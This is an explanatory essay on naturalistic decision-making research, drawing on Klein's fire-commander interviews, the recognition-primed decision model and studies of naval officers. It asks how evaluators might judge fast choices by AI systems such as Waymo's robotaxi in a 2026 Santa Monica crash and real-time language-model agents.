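# What naturalistic decision-making research implies for judging AI choices under time pressure

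## Choices made without time to deliberate, and ways of judging them

Naturalistic decision making (NDM) is the study of how experienced people decide in real settings with time pressure, uncertainty and high stakes. It developed in the 1980s through studies of fire commanders, pilots and military officers, who often have to act before they can compare their options. Some AI systems now have to do the same, and their evaluators must decide what counts as a good choice when there was no time to deliberate.

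A crash in Santa Monica, California, shows the predicament. At about 8:30 a.m. on January 23, 2026, an empty driverless Waymo robotaxi was heading north past a line of stopped vehicles near an elementary school. A nine-year-old girl got out of the last vehicle in the line and hurried across the road through the gap in front of it. The NTSB, the US agency that investigates transport accidents, reports in *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026) that the car was travelling at 17 mph, braked, and struck her near its front right headlight. She fell, then walked to the curb with minor injuries.

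At 17 mph, a car covers about 25 feet per second. If the software had spent half a second comparing braking with swerving, the car would have gone another 12 feet without slowing before doing either. Waiting was therefore also an option, and probably the worst one.

### The study of decisions in the field

The psychologist Gary Klein cites a short definition of naturalistic decision making (NDM): "The way people actually make decisions." The word "actually" is a criticism of older laboratory research, in which psychologists typically gave novices artificial tasks and measured how far their answers fell from the mathematically best one. According to Klein (1997), in *Making Decisions in Natural Environments*, attempts to use that research for military training and decision aids had been very disappointing. In 1985 the US Army Research Institute began funding studies of experienced people at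 work instead. The early studies included interviews with fireground commanders, who made most of their decisions in under a minute.

In September 1989 the institute sponsored a three-day workshop in Dayton, Ohio. Over thirty people came from the military, NASA, private firms and universities. Their subjects ranged from tactical operations and medicine to weather forecasting and nuclear plant control, and part of the workshop's purpose was to find out what they had in common. The resulting book, *Decision Making in Action* by Klein, Orasanu and colleagues (1993), was the field's first shared statement.

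In its opening chapter, Judith Orasanu and Terry Connolly argue that decision research had focused mostly on what they call the "decision event", in which one person surveys a fixed set of alternatives, weighs the likely consequences of each, and picks one. They contrast this with a fire in a four-story apartment building. The commander sees nothing at the front, goes round the side, and finds a laundry chute burning in the basement. He sends crews to the first and second floors to put the fire out from above, but they report that it has already passed them. Smoke is now pouring from the eaves, so he calls a second unit and switches his crew from fighting the fire to searching the building room by room. Everyone gets out, but the building is gutted. All this could be described as a choice among fixed options, with a weight for each goal and a rating for each option, but Orasanu and Connolly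 think that description loses something. Commanders in such incidents put much of their effort into working out what kind of fire they have.

The chapter lists eight features of settings like this one. Few settings have all eight at their most difficult.

1. Ill-structured problems: nobody hands the decision maker a list of options, and several answers may be equally good.
2. Uncertain dynamic environments: information is partial or wrong, and the situation changes while the person decides.
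3. Shifting, ill-defined or competing goals: the commander was trying to save a building until he had to save the people in it.
4. Action/feedback loops: decisions come in strings, and an action can also be a way of finding out, as when a doctor's first drug doubles as a test of the diagnosis.
5. Time stress: this can mean seconds at a fire, or a single weekend for a company's whole strategy.
6. High stakes: the outcome matters to the people deciding, as it rarely does to a volunteer in a laboratory.
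7. Multiple players: several people share the decision and may not share the same picture of what is going on.
8. Organizational goals and norms: the employer's rules and standard procedures shape the choice along with the individual's preferences.

Klein holds that a commander who never compares options still makes a decision, because reasonable alternatives were available and someone with less experience might have taken one. He calls such a moment a decision point, whether or not the person noticed the alternatives. The definition applies easily to machines, since an evaluator can ask whether a car should have braked without assuming that the car deliberated.

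### Three ways an AI can act before deliberating

Engineers can do the deliberating in advance and store the answers, as they did for ACAS X, a system that warns pilots of an impending midair collision. *Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance System* (Kochenderfer, Holland and Chryssanthacopoulos, 2012) describes how the designers divide the possible situations (the positions and velocities of the two aircraft) into as many as ten million states. They assign a large penalty to a near-collision and a small one to each instruction the system gives a pilot. A program then starts at the moment of possible collision and works backwards. For each state one step earlier, it scores every available instruction by adding the penalty for giving it to the average penalty of the states that might follow, weighted by their likelihood. It keeps the instruction with the lowest total and moves back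 another step. The computation takes about ten minutes on a desktop computer. In flight, the system estimates where the aircraft are and looks up the stored answer once a second.

The quantity in that table is a form of expected utility with the sign reversed. Expected utility is the value of each possible result of an action multiplied by its probability, summed over the results. With invented values of −10,000 for a collision and −5 for disturbing the pilot, the sum for two actions might run:

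Advise a climb: 0.001 × (−10,000) + 1 × (−5) = −15
Stay silent: 0.004 × (−10,000) = −40

Here the climb scores higher. If silence carried a collision risk of only 0.0012, its score would be −12 and the system should stay silent, even though the climb would still be very slightly safer. Decision theorists and NDM researchers have long disputed whether such calculations are the right way to judge quick choices.

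Designers who deliberate in advance have to guess what people will do. TCAS, the older system that ACAS X was meant to replace, ran on hand-written rules that did not account for the full range of pilots' responses. Over Überlingen, Germany, in 2002, one pilot followed an air traffic controller's instruction that conflicted with the system's. Under its rules, TCAS could not reverse its advice to the other aircraft, and the two collided.

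A table of this size is also unwieldy, and Julian, Lopez and colleagues worked on shrinking it in *Policy Compression for Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems*. A policy here is the rule or trained disposition that maps situations to actions, as distinct from any single action. A table can hold a policy, and so can a trained neural network, which will produce some answer even for a situation that nobody listed.

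A reactive agent is a network that goes straight from situation to action without written reasoning. Schneider, Schneider and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason in Real-Time*, trained one from a small language model to play Frogger, the arcade game in which a frog has to cross a busy road. It receives the state of the game and outputs a move almost at once. Training shaped the move, but no one ever wrote out the costs of a given move in a given position, whereas the ACAS X program does this for every state in its table.

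Most current language-model agents reason in writing before they act, usually in settings that Schneider and colleagues call synchronous, where the environment changes only after the agent acts. In a real-time setting, the environment keeps changing while the agent reasons. If the agent has produced no action by the end of an interval, the game registers a null action and moves on, so the frog stays where it is as traffic approaches. Even an agent that finishes may have reasoned from a position that no longer exists, which the researchers call the stale state problem, and a move that was safe when it began reasoning can be fatal by the time it acts.

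Real systems can mix these designs. Jones (2025) reported in *Waymo opens up about safety tech as autonomous cars face scrutiny* that Waymo uses both fast- and slow-thinking AI to predict what other road users will do. In its public account of the Santa Monica crash, Waymo did not specify which components ordered the braking.

The design determines what an evaluator can inspect afterwards. Anyone with the ACAS X table can look up how each alternative scored by the designers' own figures. A reactive agent leaves little to inspect besides its action, unless the evaluator probes the network itself. An interrupted reasoner leaves a partial argument, and it may be hard to tell whether that argument affected what the system did next.

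### Seconds, tokens and hurry

A minute is quick for a fire commander, but pilots have to act within seconds. TCAS, the aircraft collision-avoidance system, allows five seconds for the pilot to respond. In a simplified version of the table used by ACAS X, the best option with fewer than five seconds left is to give no instruction, presumably because nobody could act on it in time. Looking up the instruction takes well under a second.

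Schneider and colleagues set a language model's time budget (how long it has before the situation moves on) in tokens, the words or pieces of words it generates, so that the results do not depend on the hardware. Their tightest budget was 50 tokens, enough for a sentence or two of reasoning, and the loosest in their main comparison was 400. A computer that generates 100 tokens a second takes four seconds to generate 400, and one four times as fast takes one second. A time limit in seconds is therefore not very informative about the pressure on an AI agent unless we also know how much the agent can do in that time.

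A decision can be fast without being hurried. Another of Orasanu and Connolly's cases concerns a banker with attacks of agonizing pain in his face. An emergency physician suspects stress, a dentist replaces two fillings, an endodontist performs a root canal, and the attacks get worse. A neurologist, under no pressure to hurry, then recognises a classic nerve disorder within five minutes. Klein likewise found that design engineers, who work under little time pressure, often decide by recognising a situation without comparing options. Speed alone is therefore poor evidence that an agent lacked time. Reactive agents, for example, answer just as quickly when they have plenty of time. If one of them chooses badly when it had an hour to decide, the emergency does not excuse the choice, though the decision to deploy an agent that cannot use the hour may deserve some scrutiny.

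### Four things an evaluator might judge

Judging the Santa Monica car by its result would mean judging it for much that was outside its control. The car hit a child, which is bad, but her injuries were minor, which is much better than it might have been. Waymo's *A commitment to transparency and road safety* (2026) gives the speed at contact as under 6 mph. If the girl had hesitated for a second beside the stopped vehicle, the same software braking in the same way might have missed her, and nobody outside the company would have heard of it.

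Another approach is to ask what a competent person would have done. According to Waymo's model, a fully attentive human driver would have struck her at about 14 mph. A car at 14 mph has more than five times the energy it has at 6 mph, so the software did well on this comparison, though Waymo is evaluating its own software. Negligence law uses a similar test. N.C.P.I.-Civil's *Negligence Issue* (2022), a model instruction for North Carolina juries, states that a person in a sudden emergency need not show the judgment that more time would have allowed. The person's duty is to take the care that a reasonable and prudent person would take in the same circumstances.

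That instruction protects only people who met the emergency "through no negligence of their own", so the process behind the choice matters, including what the agent did before the emergency. The court in *Rodgers v. Carter* quoted the standard American summary of the rule, under which acting properly once the danger has appeared does not excuse earlier fault. The US road-safety regulator, NHTSA, is also examining earlier conduct. Its *Waymo AV striking a child in the area of a school* (2026) opened an investigation, five days after the crash, into whether the car used "appropriate caution" so close to a school at drop-off time, with children, a crossing guard and double-parked vehicles nearby. The NTSB places the collision in a 25-mph school zone, about 40 feet past the end of a 15-mph one. A car travelling at a steady 17 mph covers 40 feet in about 1.6 seconds. The NTSB had not determined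 the cause when it issued its preliminary account in March 2026.

The comparison with a human driver may look less favourable once approach speed is considered. Waymo's figure is for an attentive driver "in this same situation", which seems to mean one already approaching at the same speed when the girl appeared. A careful parent might have been driving more slowly. Newer models could in principle account for this. In June, Waymo (2026) introduced one that builds on *Active inference as a model of collision avoidance behavior in human drivers* (Schumann, Engström and colleagues, 2026). The company says the model can represent how a competent driver anticipates a risk and avoids the conflict altogether.

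Finally, one could judge the policy over many cases rather than by the single crash. Waymo reports 271.3 million miles without a human driver through June 2026. In those miles its cars were in 7 crashes that injured a pedestrian, while average human drivers in the same areas would have been in about 93. The count includes crashes regardless of fault, so the Santa Monica crash is presumably one of the seven. Seven is a small number, but even 14 would be about 85% fewer than the human estimate. That estimate is less certain because it is based on police reports, which Waymo scales up using a national estimate of how many injury crashes go unreported. Waymo concedes that no perfect comparison exists, and Quartz (2026) adds that the cars drive only on urban roads that have been mapped beforehand.

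The policy looks very good on this measure, and the crash barely changes the result. But the 93% reduction is an average over all kinds of streets and hours. A fleet could achieve it while driving a little too fast past schools at 8:30 a.m., which is the conduct NHTSA is asking about.

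## What fire and naval commanders said in interviews

Much of the evidence that experienced people act without comparing options comes from a small set of interviews. In 1985, researchers asked 26 fire officers from Ohio and Indianapolis to describe incidents that had tested them as commanders. Klein, Calderwood and Clinton-Cirocco (1988), in *Rapid Decision Making on the Fire Ground*, report that the officers averaged 23 years of experience and none had less than 12. The 32 incidents they described were 29 fires, two rescues and a gas leak. The sample was not random, because three of the ten departments that the researchers approached declined to take part and some of the others chose which officers could talk.

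The officers mostly described thinking of one option and acting on it. The researchers had expected officers short of time to compare only two options, and had thought even that a radical hypothesis.

### How the interviews worked

The study relied on commanders' memories of past incidents. Most of the incidents were less than a year old, though four were more than five years old. Watching real fires would have been more direct, and the researchers rode along on a few calls. But serious fires are rare, and keeping observers on standby cost too much for the little they saw.

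The interviewer first let the officer tell the whole story, from the alarm onwards, without asking questions. They then went back over it together to build a timeline of what happened when, how long it took, and what the officer could see or hear, or had been told, at each moment. Going over the same events from a new angle also helps people remember more, and the technique has worked in interviews with eyewitnesses to crimes. A session took about two hours, and coding it took another three to seven.

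The researchers used the timeline to mark 156 decision points, about five per incident. At each point, they asked what the officer wanted to achieve, what information he had, what other options he considered, how he chose, and where a less experienced officer might have gone wrong. They first pressed for signs that he had calculated or weighed one option against another, and asked how else he had decided only if he could offer none. This order made it less likely that the officers were saying what the interviewers wanted to hear.

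Many officers found the questions odd. In *Naturalistic Decision Making and Wildland Firefighting*, a talk to wildland firefighters, Klein (1995) recalled that each expert had told the researchers he never made decisions and simply followed procedures. One of them had taken his hoses inside a burning house. Klein, who would have been tempted to stay outside, asked why. The officer explained that spraying from outside would only push the fire deeper into the building. He had taken account of the type of fire, the structure of the house and its distance from other buildings, yet it never occurred to him that he had an alternative. He did have one, since an officer in the original study, describing what may be the same fire, complained that people who should know better attack from outside too often.

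The researchers also planned to have the officers rate, from 1 to 4, how much pressure they had been under. The officers found this hard, so the researchers mostly inferred the ratings from the timeline. Level 1 meant a stable incident, level 2 some potential for escalation, level 3 imminent loss of control, and level 4 a threat to life. The researchers placed 95 of the 156 decision points at level 3 or 4. This rating is separate from how long the decision took.

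Estimates of decision time were rough too. If an officer said he had acted "immediately", the researchers recorded less than a minute. More importantly, Klein and colleagues concede that they mainly measured the time to choose an action and left out the time to understand the situation. Suppose a commander spends three minutes walking around a building, sees smoke under the roof, and calls for more crews at once. On this measure he took under a minute. Timing an AI agent from its first sensor reading to its action would cover a longer process, so the two figures should not be compared directly.

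### How the officers chose

One fire, at an oil pumping station, differed so much from the rest that the researchers kept its figures separate.

| | Pumping station | All other incidents | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision points | 22 | 134 | 156 |
| Recognised the situation as a familiar type | 10 | 117 | 127 |
| Compared options (deliberated) | 8 | 10 | 18 |
| Worked out a new option (constructed) | 4 | 7 | 11 |
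| Took under a minute | 6 | 116 | 122 |
| Took more than five minutes | 9 | 0 | 9 |

(One of the original tables gives 132 decisions under a minute, but then its total comes to 166. The 78% in the text and the breakdown by type of decision both give 122.)

In 127 cases, or 81%, the officer recognised the situation as a familiar type and knew the usual response. The researchers found only three uses of a specific memory, which appear to be among the 127, though they had expected officers to reason from particular past fires. After hundreds of house fires, the individual cases seemed to have merged into a general type. In one of the three, a commander saw a billboard near the roof of a burning apartment building, remembered another billboard that had fallen into the street, and moved the crowd back.

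In the 18 comparisons, the officer typically had two options in mind and chose between them on a single consideration, or a few at most. Nobody listed all the options and scored them. One officer had to get a firefighter into an attic after the stairs had burned away. He chose a ladder over what remained of the staircase because it was safer. Another, concerned about a gas leak, considered whether to break into an empty house or look for somebody with a key. He decided not to break in because he worried that people already thought of firefighters as "ax-wielding morons."

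Even so, five of the ten comparisons outside the pumping station took less than a minute. In his chapter of a 1993 book with colleagues, Klein argues that commanders probably weren't comparing options, partly because analytical strategies seem unlikely to fit into less than a minute. That is plausible for a full analysis with weights and scores. But comparisons like those in the attic and gas-leak cases evidently can fit, so speed alone does not rule out that an officer briefly considered an alternative. The evidence for Klein's view is stronger for decisions under the most pressure. The researchers classed none of the 39 decision points where a life was under threat as a comparison.

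### The fire nobody recognised

The pumping station moved oil and gas from the south to the Midwest. On Christmas Eve, with a wind chill of −40°F, a storage tank ruptured and sent a wave of burning crude across a highway, where it engulfed another full tank. The field had about twenty tanks, and a chemical plant was next door. The site had no water and very little of the foam needed to put out burning oil. Fire companies came from six small towns with no agreed commander, and the masks they wore against the cold made it hard to tell who was in charge.

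None of the chiefs had seen anything like the oil tank fire. They argued over whether to drive an expensive ladder truck off the road to get closer to the tank, and decided against it because the truck might get stuck and burn. They also argued over sending men up the side of the tank, and decided that no amount of oil was worth the men's lives. Spraying foam from the highway failed because of the distance and the wind. Later they had steel pipes made to carry foam over the rim, but that failed too. One of the commanders said, "our heads were like stone." The fire took a week to contain.

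This fire accounts for all nine decisions that took more than five minutes, and for 15 of the 19 that took more than two. It also accounts for 8 of the 18 deliberated decisions, though only 22 of the 156 decision points came from it. Officers compared options at 36% of the decision points in this fire, against 7% elsewhere. Klein and colleagues attribute this to unfamiliarity, arguing that without a known type to match, the chiefs were reduced to the level of novices and had to work out the options and their drawbacks from scratch.

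The chiefs may have compared options for other reasons. They had more time than most commanders do, and they decided in groups, where people have to state their options aloud to discuss them. Time pressure does not seem to explain all of the difference. At the two lowest levels of pressure, officers outside the pumping station compared options at 5 of 42 decision points, while those at the pumping station did so at 7 or more of 19. But the levels are crude, and low pressure at the pumping station could mean having hours to decide. The researchers acknowledge that the deliberation may reflect how groups decide more than how individuals do.

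The way the fire ended favours the unfamiliarity explanation. After several failures, including one by a team of supposed experts from an oil company, the pipeline company called in two specialists who had dealt with fires on this scale. According to the chiefs, the two men knew at once what to do, which equipment to order and how to run the operation. The fire, the weather and the crowd of people in charge were the same as before, but people with the right experience apparently did not have to puzzle over what to do. We have only the chiefs' word for this, and they may have exaggerated because they were impressed.

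The chiefs took hours because they did not know what they were looking at, and their slowness made this obvious to anyone watching. A reactive agent would act as quickly at the pumping station as at an ordinary house fire, so an evaluator would need some other way to find out that the situation was unfamiliar to it.

### Experts, novices and cadets

A later fireground study, led by Roberta Calderwood, compared experienced commanders with novices. By then the researchers had adopted a stricter test of recognition, under which a decision counted as analytical if the officer contrasted two options even briefly. In the 1993 book by Klein and colleagues, Klein presents the study's results alongside those of four others.

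| People interviewed or observed | Decision points | Handled by recognition |
|---|---|---|
| Urban fire commanders (1985 study) | 156 | 80% |
| Expert fire commanders | 48 | 58% |
| Novice fire commanders | 33 | 46% |
| Wildfire command teams | 110 | 51% |
| Tank platoon leaders in training | 55 | 42% |
| Design engineers | 51 | 60% |

Klein reads the table as evidence that people with less experience rely more on analysis. The differences are in that direction, but the evidence is weak. The percentages for the fire commanders correspond to about 28 of 48 decision points for the experts and 15 of 33 for the novices, a gap that could easily arise by chance.

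The share of decisions made by recognition differed more between two groups of seasoned fire commanders (80% and 58%) than between experts and novices, probably because the studies counted different kinds of decisions. Klein explains that the 1985 study included every decision point, even trivial ones, whereas the later study included only nonroutine command decisions. The original report, however, describes its decision points as non-trivial. Within a single study, wildfire commanders used recognition for 56% of their decisions about fighting the fire but only 39% of their decisions about the organisation, such as whether to relieve someone of command. I would not put much weight on any one of these percentages, and the 80% figure for experts does not generalise from one job to another.

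The tank platoon leaders were cadets in their first ten days of training, yet they handled 42% of their decision points by recognition, not far below the 51% for wildfire commanders with 24 years of experience. The cadets cannot have had much to recognise, so acting on the first idea that comes to mind evidently takes no expertise, and the classification does not separate a veteran's apt recognition from a beginner's guess. An evaluator who learned only that an agent had acted without comparing options would therefore know very little about whether it was competent.

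### Officers on naval cruisers

Researchers used a refined version of the same interview with officers on AEGIS cruisers, US Navy ships built to defend against aircraft and missiles. *Decision Making in the AEGIS Combat Information Center* (Kaempf, Miller and Wolf, 1993) draws on interviews with 31 experienced personnel about 14 real incidents. Of the 183 decisions identified, 103 were about what was going on, such as who an aircraft belonged to or what its pilot intended. When choosing an action, the officers generated 95% of their options by recognition and compared several options in only 5% of decisions.

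That 5% is only about four decisions, if the remaining 80 were all choices of action. The larger result is that more than half of all the decisions were about understanding the situation. For these, the officers either matched what they saw to something they had seen before or built a story to explain it. Morrison, Kelly and colleagues (1996), in *Tactical decision making under stress (TADMUS) decision support system*, cite a related analysis by the same researchers that put matching at 87% and story building at 12%.

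If commanders put most of their effort into assessing the situation, most of their mistakes may happen at that stage too. Morrison and colleagues, working in a program the Navy set up after one of its cruisers shot down an Iranian airliner, describe simulator tests of experienced officers in crowded, ambiguous scenarios. The officers behaved much as one would expect from the interviews, but they periodically lost track of what was happening. They confused one aircraft's number with another's (7003 for 7033), misremembered whether an aircraft was climbing or descending, attributed past events to the wrong aircraft, and kept their first assessment of a threat regardless of new information.

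Interviews are a poor way to find errors like these. An officer who confused two aircraft and never discovered it would later give a sincere and coherent account of his decision. Every step might look reasonable, because the mistake was in what he believed he was seeing. The experimenters caught such errors in the simulator because they knew where the aircraft really were.

The Navy group then built a display based on how officers said they decided, and tested it with eight expert teams. With the display, the teams sent fewer messages to clarify the situation, identified more of the critical aircraft and ships early on, and took more defensive actions against imminent threats. This suggests that the group had learned something useful from the interviews, but it does not confirm the officers' account in detail, because the test could not separate the effects of the display's various parts.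 One part, which compared an aircraft with a template of known threats, ought to have suited people who decide by matching, but the officers did not much like it and the designers dropped it.

### What the interviews leave open

Klein and colleagues acknowledge the limits of the fireground study and say they do not offer their data as firm evidence for the recognition-primed decision model, the account of expert choice they built from it.

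Coding is probably the least worrying problem. Two or more researchers reviewed each incident, but they did not formally check whether they would classify the same decision the same way. A later check found 87% to 94% agreement, which is good. This means that researchers reading the same account usually classify it the same way, but it doesn't show whether the account is true.

A bigger problem is that many of the alternatives came from the interviewers' prompting. The researchers required at least two options for a decision point, and usually the officer could not think of a second. They then asked what a foolish novice might have done, and sometimes suggested an option themselves. This is a sensible way to find decision points, because people do overlook alternatives, but it raises the share of recognition. If the interviewer has to supply the alternative, the officer did not compare options,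 so the case almost automatically counts as recognition. The 81% is therefore best read as a share of the moments when an outsider could see another option, which is a much larger set than the moments when the officer felt any doubt.

By 1985, psychologists had long disagreed about how reliably people can describe their own thinking. Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson had argued in 1977 that people often cannot report what influenced them, citing experiments in which volunteers seemed unaware of how certain stimuli had affected their answers. Other psychologists replied that those experiments had invited people to speculate about their motives. Klein and colleagues accepted this criticism, so they avoided asking why an officer had acted and instead asked what he saw, heard and thought at a given moment, which is closer to testimony about events. They still acknowledge that the officers' recall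 may be wrong.

In the 1993 book by Klein and colleagues, Klein concedes that the officers might have been comparing options unconsciously, or might have been unreliable. He replies that nobody can prove that something isn't happening, so the burden of proof falls on those who think the officers were comparing options. I don't find this very persuasive, because the claim that the officers recognised the situation and acted is also about what happened in their heads, and it needs just as much support. The safer conclusion is that the officers were not aware of comparing options and that many of them acted too quickly for a lengthy analysis.

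In a related study, *Protocol Analysis of Expert/Novice Command Decision Making during Simulated Fire Ground Incidents*, Calderwood, Crandall and Baynes reduced the reliance on memory by recording what firefighters said while they played the commander at a simulated fire. One limitation is that no lives were at stake.

The interviews are more reliable when they deal with cues. In a fire at a plastics factory, the commander had his crew spray the apparent source of the smoke and waited for the smoke to turn whitish, which should happen within 30 to 60 seconds if the water is reaching the heart of the fire. It didn't, so he concluded that the fire was further inside. His men on the roof then reported that it felt spongy. He went up, felt it, and ordered everyone off. Other people can check whether smoke changes colour in that way, and whether a roof feels spongy before it gives way, without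 trusting the commander's insight into his own mind.

Klein and MacGregor (1988), in *Knowledge Elicitation of Recognition-Primed Decision Making*, turned this strength into a general method. Their interviewers ask about cues, the causes an expert thinks are at work, moments when the goal changed, errors, and information the expert wished they had. They also ask hypothetical questions, such as what might have happened if the commander had not acted. The answers can show what the commander expected, even if he never put it into words at the time.

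### Deciding quickly and deciding well

The fireground researchers studied how officers made decisions and did not score whether the decisions were correct, though they noticed some errors of judgment. One of their best examples of quick thinking also shows how hard the scoring would have been.

A semi-conscious woman was hanging from a metal sign support below a highway overpass, with two firefighters holding her arms and legs. The commander worked through his options in less than a minute. He imagined fitting the standard rescue harness and saw that turning her over would endanger everyone. He rejected a second kind of strap for similar reasons and could not think of a safe new way to use it. Then he thought of the belt that firefighters use to clip themselves to ladders. It fastens from behind with one buckle.

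His crew got the belt on, but it was made to fit over a firefighter's heavy coat, and she was slender, so she slipped through it. She fell into the arms of a crew that had come up on a ladder from below. Afterwards, the commander realised that he could have tied a rope to her wrists. He had never thought of it, because firefighters no longer considered rope a main rescue tool.

Judged by the result, the decision was fine because she survived, though the belt failed and it was the ladder crew who saved her. The commander's reasoning looks impressive because he imagined each option in use and found real faults in the first ones, though he missed the fault in the belt. Other commanders, given time to think, might well have preferred the rope, but it is much less clear that they would have thought of it in under a minute. We can make all these judgments from the interview, but we can't tell from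 it which one should decide whether he chose well.

Klein told the wildland firefighters that he had searched a database of decisions and found 25 that had been labelled poor. Lack of experience was by far the most common cause. Fewer came from a lack of timely information, and in some the person had the information but explained away each warning sign. Klein did not say how many decisions he had searched, so we cannot work out how often experts decided badly. We also don't know whether the people who labelled the decisions poor already knew the outcomes.

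Naturalistic researchers sometimes treat experts as the measure of quality instead of asking how good their decisions are. Klein writes in his 1997 survey that in tasks with no right answer, "the strategies used by experts are treated as the standard." This is reasonable for designing training, because somebody has to serve as the model, but it is circular as a test of whether experts choose well. Klein and MacGregor make the more careful claim that recognition lets people proceed reasonably in many situations but does not ensure the best result.

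Many respected commanders said in interviews that they act on a single option, so doing the same is not in itself a fault in an AI agent. The agent's first idea may still be bad, though, and we would need evidence from outside its own account to tell.

### Asking an AI agent why it acted

After an incident, an evaluator can ask a language-model agent the same questions the fire officers were asked, including what it noticed, what else it could have done and what it expected to happen. The agent will usually have an answer, but the doubts about the officers' answers apply here too. An officer also remembers being at the fire, however faintly, whereas a model that answers afterwards may have only the written record of what it received and did. It can compose a sensible reason for the action from that record, but so could a different model that wasn't involved, so a plausible answer is weak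 evidence about what actually produced the choice.

Reasoning that an agent writes before it acts is better evidence in one respect, because it doesn't rely on memory. The same is true of the words that Calderwood and colleagues recorded during simulated fires. But a record made at the time can still be incomplete. A firefighter thinking aloud may react to the colour of the smoke without mentioning it, and an agent's action may depend on a feature of the situation that its written reasoning leaves out.

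Evaluators of software have a large advantage over people who interview fire officers because they can often rerun the incident. When Klein and MacGregor's interviewers asked what would have happened if things had been different, the expert could only imagine it, but an evaluator can change one detail and observe what an AI agent does. If an agent driving a car reports that it slowed down because a child was standing by the road, the evaluator can restore the same scene without the child and let the agent choose again. If it slows down just as much, it didn't need the child's presence to brake, and its explanation is at best incomplete. If it no longer slows down, the result supports the explanation, although the agent may also have been reacting to a parked van that it never mentioned. Some agents act differently on identical inputs, so the evaluator would need to run each version several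 times.

This approach also works when the agent wrote no reasoning. An evaluator cannot usefully ask a reactive agent for its thoughts, but can vary the child's distance, the car's speed and the light, and record where the action changes. This produces a list of the cues the policy responds to, comparable to the smoke colours and spongy roofs that the researchers collected from fire officers, and it does not depend on anyone's self-knowledge. The evaluator would have to supply the alternatives, as the researchers sometimes did in 1985. Those alternatives can show that the agent could have done something better, but not that it considered the better action and rejected it.

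## The recognition-primed decision model

Gary Klein based the recognition-primed decision (RPD) model on the fire officers' accounts. In this model, an expert recognises a situation as typical, thinks of one fitting action and takes it, sometimes after imagining how it would go. Klein calls the decision "primed" because recognition only suggests an action, which the expert may still change after finding a fault in it.

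### What recognition supplies

In his chapter of the 1993 book by Klein and colleagues, Klein argues that recognising a situation gives an expert four things at once. The laundry-chute fire is a good example. When the commander looked through the basement window, he took the fire for one that had only just started up the shaft, and this reading supplied:

1. Relevant cues: how far up the shaft the fire had climbed.
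2. Expectancies, or what he should observe next if his reading was right: his crews would get above the fire in time.
3. Plausible goals: putting the fire out, since there still seemed to be time.
4. A typical action: sending crews with hoses to the first and second floors.

Once the commander realised that the fire was engulfing the whole building, his goal, the cues that mattered, his expectations and his actions all changed together. His goal became rescue. He now focused on the front stairway, which people could use to escape, instead of the side stairway where his crews had been working. He expected that the fire might spread too fast to get everyone out, so he ordered a search and called for help.

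Getting all four at once saves time, but one misreading can make them all wrong. A commander who misjudges a fire will watch the wrong cues and pursue the wrong goal. Expectancies are the main safeguard, because events can contradict them.

### Matching, diagnosing and imagining

In a simple match, one of the model's three variants, the expert recognises the situation and does the usual thing at once, such as taking a hose to a kitchen fire.

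If the situation is unclear, the expert has to diagnose it first, by gathering information or looking for a story that explains the facts. One of Klein's examples is an Israeli general who had to decide what to do about a Libyan airliner that was off course. It seemed about to land, then fled west. The general tried to imagine why a legitimate pilot would do that. He couldn't, so he concluded that the flight was not legitimate and had it forced down. The airliner was in fact lost, and more than a hundred people died. Klein writes that even in retrospect it is hard to specify a better strategy. But the general treated his failure to think of an innocent explanation as evidence that there wasn't one, which is risky under time pressure.

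In the remaining variant, the expert understands the situation but has doubts about the action, so imagines carrying it out before accepting, amending or rejecting it. At one forest fire, a staff member noted that a slight shift in the wind could bring the fire across the road crews were using. The others saw the danger, so they closed the road and switched to a less convenient one without comparing the merits of the two.

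*Aviation Decision Making and Situation Awareness Study*, a review for the US Army by Roth, Klein and Ernst (2021; Devorah Klein, not Gary), describes a helicopter commander who was three minutes from a house where his soldiers were to capture a man when he saw a wall around it that had not been in the pre-flight images. The standard procedure was to land outside, but the soldiers had no ladders, and getting past the wall would give the man time to react. The commander imagined landing inside the wall instead. He worked out which way the helicopter should face to give the soldiers a straight run to the door, and checked the idea with the ground commander. The soldiers captured the man within minutes.

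Imagining an action catches only the faults that the person thinks of, as the failure of the ladder belt at the highway overpass showed.

### Taking the first workable option

Klein borrows the economist Herbert Simon's word "satisficing" for choosing the first option that works. The alternative, optimizing, means rating all the options and choosing the best.

As a made-up example, suppose a commander needs 10 seconds to imagine an option and 3 seconds to rate one option on one criterion. If his first idea works, he can start after 10 seconds. Ranking four options on five criteria takes 20 ratings, or one minute. If the fire forces him to act after 30 seconds, a commander who imagines one option at a time probably has something ready, while one who ranks options has finished only half his ratings. Klein counts this constant readiness to act as one of the main advantages of recognition.

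A commander who decides this way may never think of a better option, such as the rope at the overpass. How much this matters depends on how good first ideas tend to be. Klein accepts that some tasks call for optimizing. An officer trying to anticipate an enemy's worst move should not stop at the first plausible answer, and relying on recognition there can lead to "tunnel vision and self-deception." Klein also finds that people compare options more when the data are abstract, when the problem involves many combinations, or when they must justify the choice to others.

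Comparing options to justify a decision can be a formality. In *RPD*, a memoir on the website of Klein's company, ShadowBox Training, an Army officer recalls an unwritten rule that staff should present their preferred plan as the middle option. Once, the battalion commander chose the outlandish option instead because he thought it would surprise the enemy, and the unit did poorly in the exercise. A neat comparison of three plans in an AI agent's written reasoning may also be a formality.

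### The basement fire

The case that best illustrates the model comes from Klein's *Sources of Power* (1998). A lieutenant led a hose crew into a one-story house to fight a fire in the kitchen at the back. They sprayed the fire, but it roared back. They tried again with the same result, then retreated a few steps. The lieutenant felt that something was wrong, though he could not tell what, and ordered everyone out. The floor where they had been standing collapsed as soon as they left, because the main fire was in a basement that the lieutenant did not know existed.

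He put his decision down to a sixth sense. Under close questioning, he recalled three things that had not fitted a kitchen fire.

| What he expected | What he found | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Water would beat the fire back | It had no effect | The main fire was below him, out of reach |
| The living room would be fairly cool | It was very hot | Heat was rising through the floor |
| A fire that hot would be noisy | It was very quiet | The floor muffled the sound |

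In the model's terms, he began with a simple match (a small kitchen fire) and the typical action (spraying it from inside). When his expectancies failed, he tried once more and then stopped trusting his reading of the fire. He never worked out what was happening, but leaving the building made sense for almost any fire he did not understand, and would have done little harm if he had been wrong. An AI agent may not need the right explanation either, as long as it notices that its own has failed and has a safe fallback.

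The case illustrates the model well but is a weak test of it. The lieutenant described the cues after he knew about the basement, so he may have pieced the explanation together from the result. We also don't know how often commanders feel uneasy and withdraw from houses whose floors then hold. Withdrawing would look overcautious in those cases, though it might have been just as sensible. Accounts of the case also differ in their details. Roth and colleagues say the kitchen floor collapsed, while Klein puts the crew in the living room.

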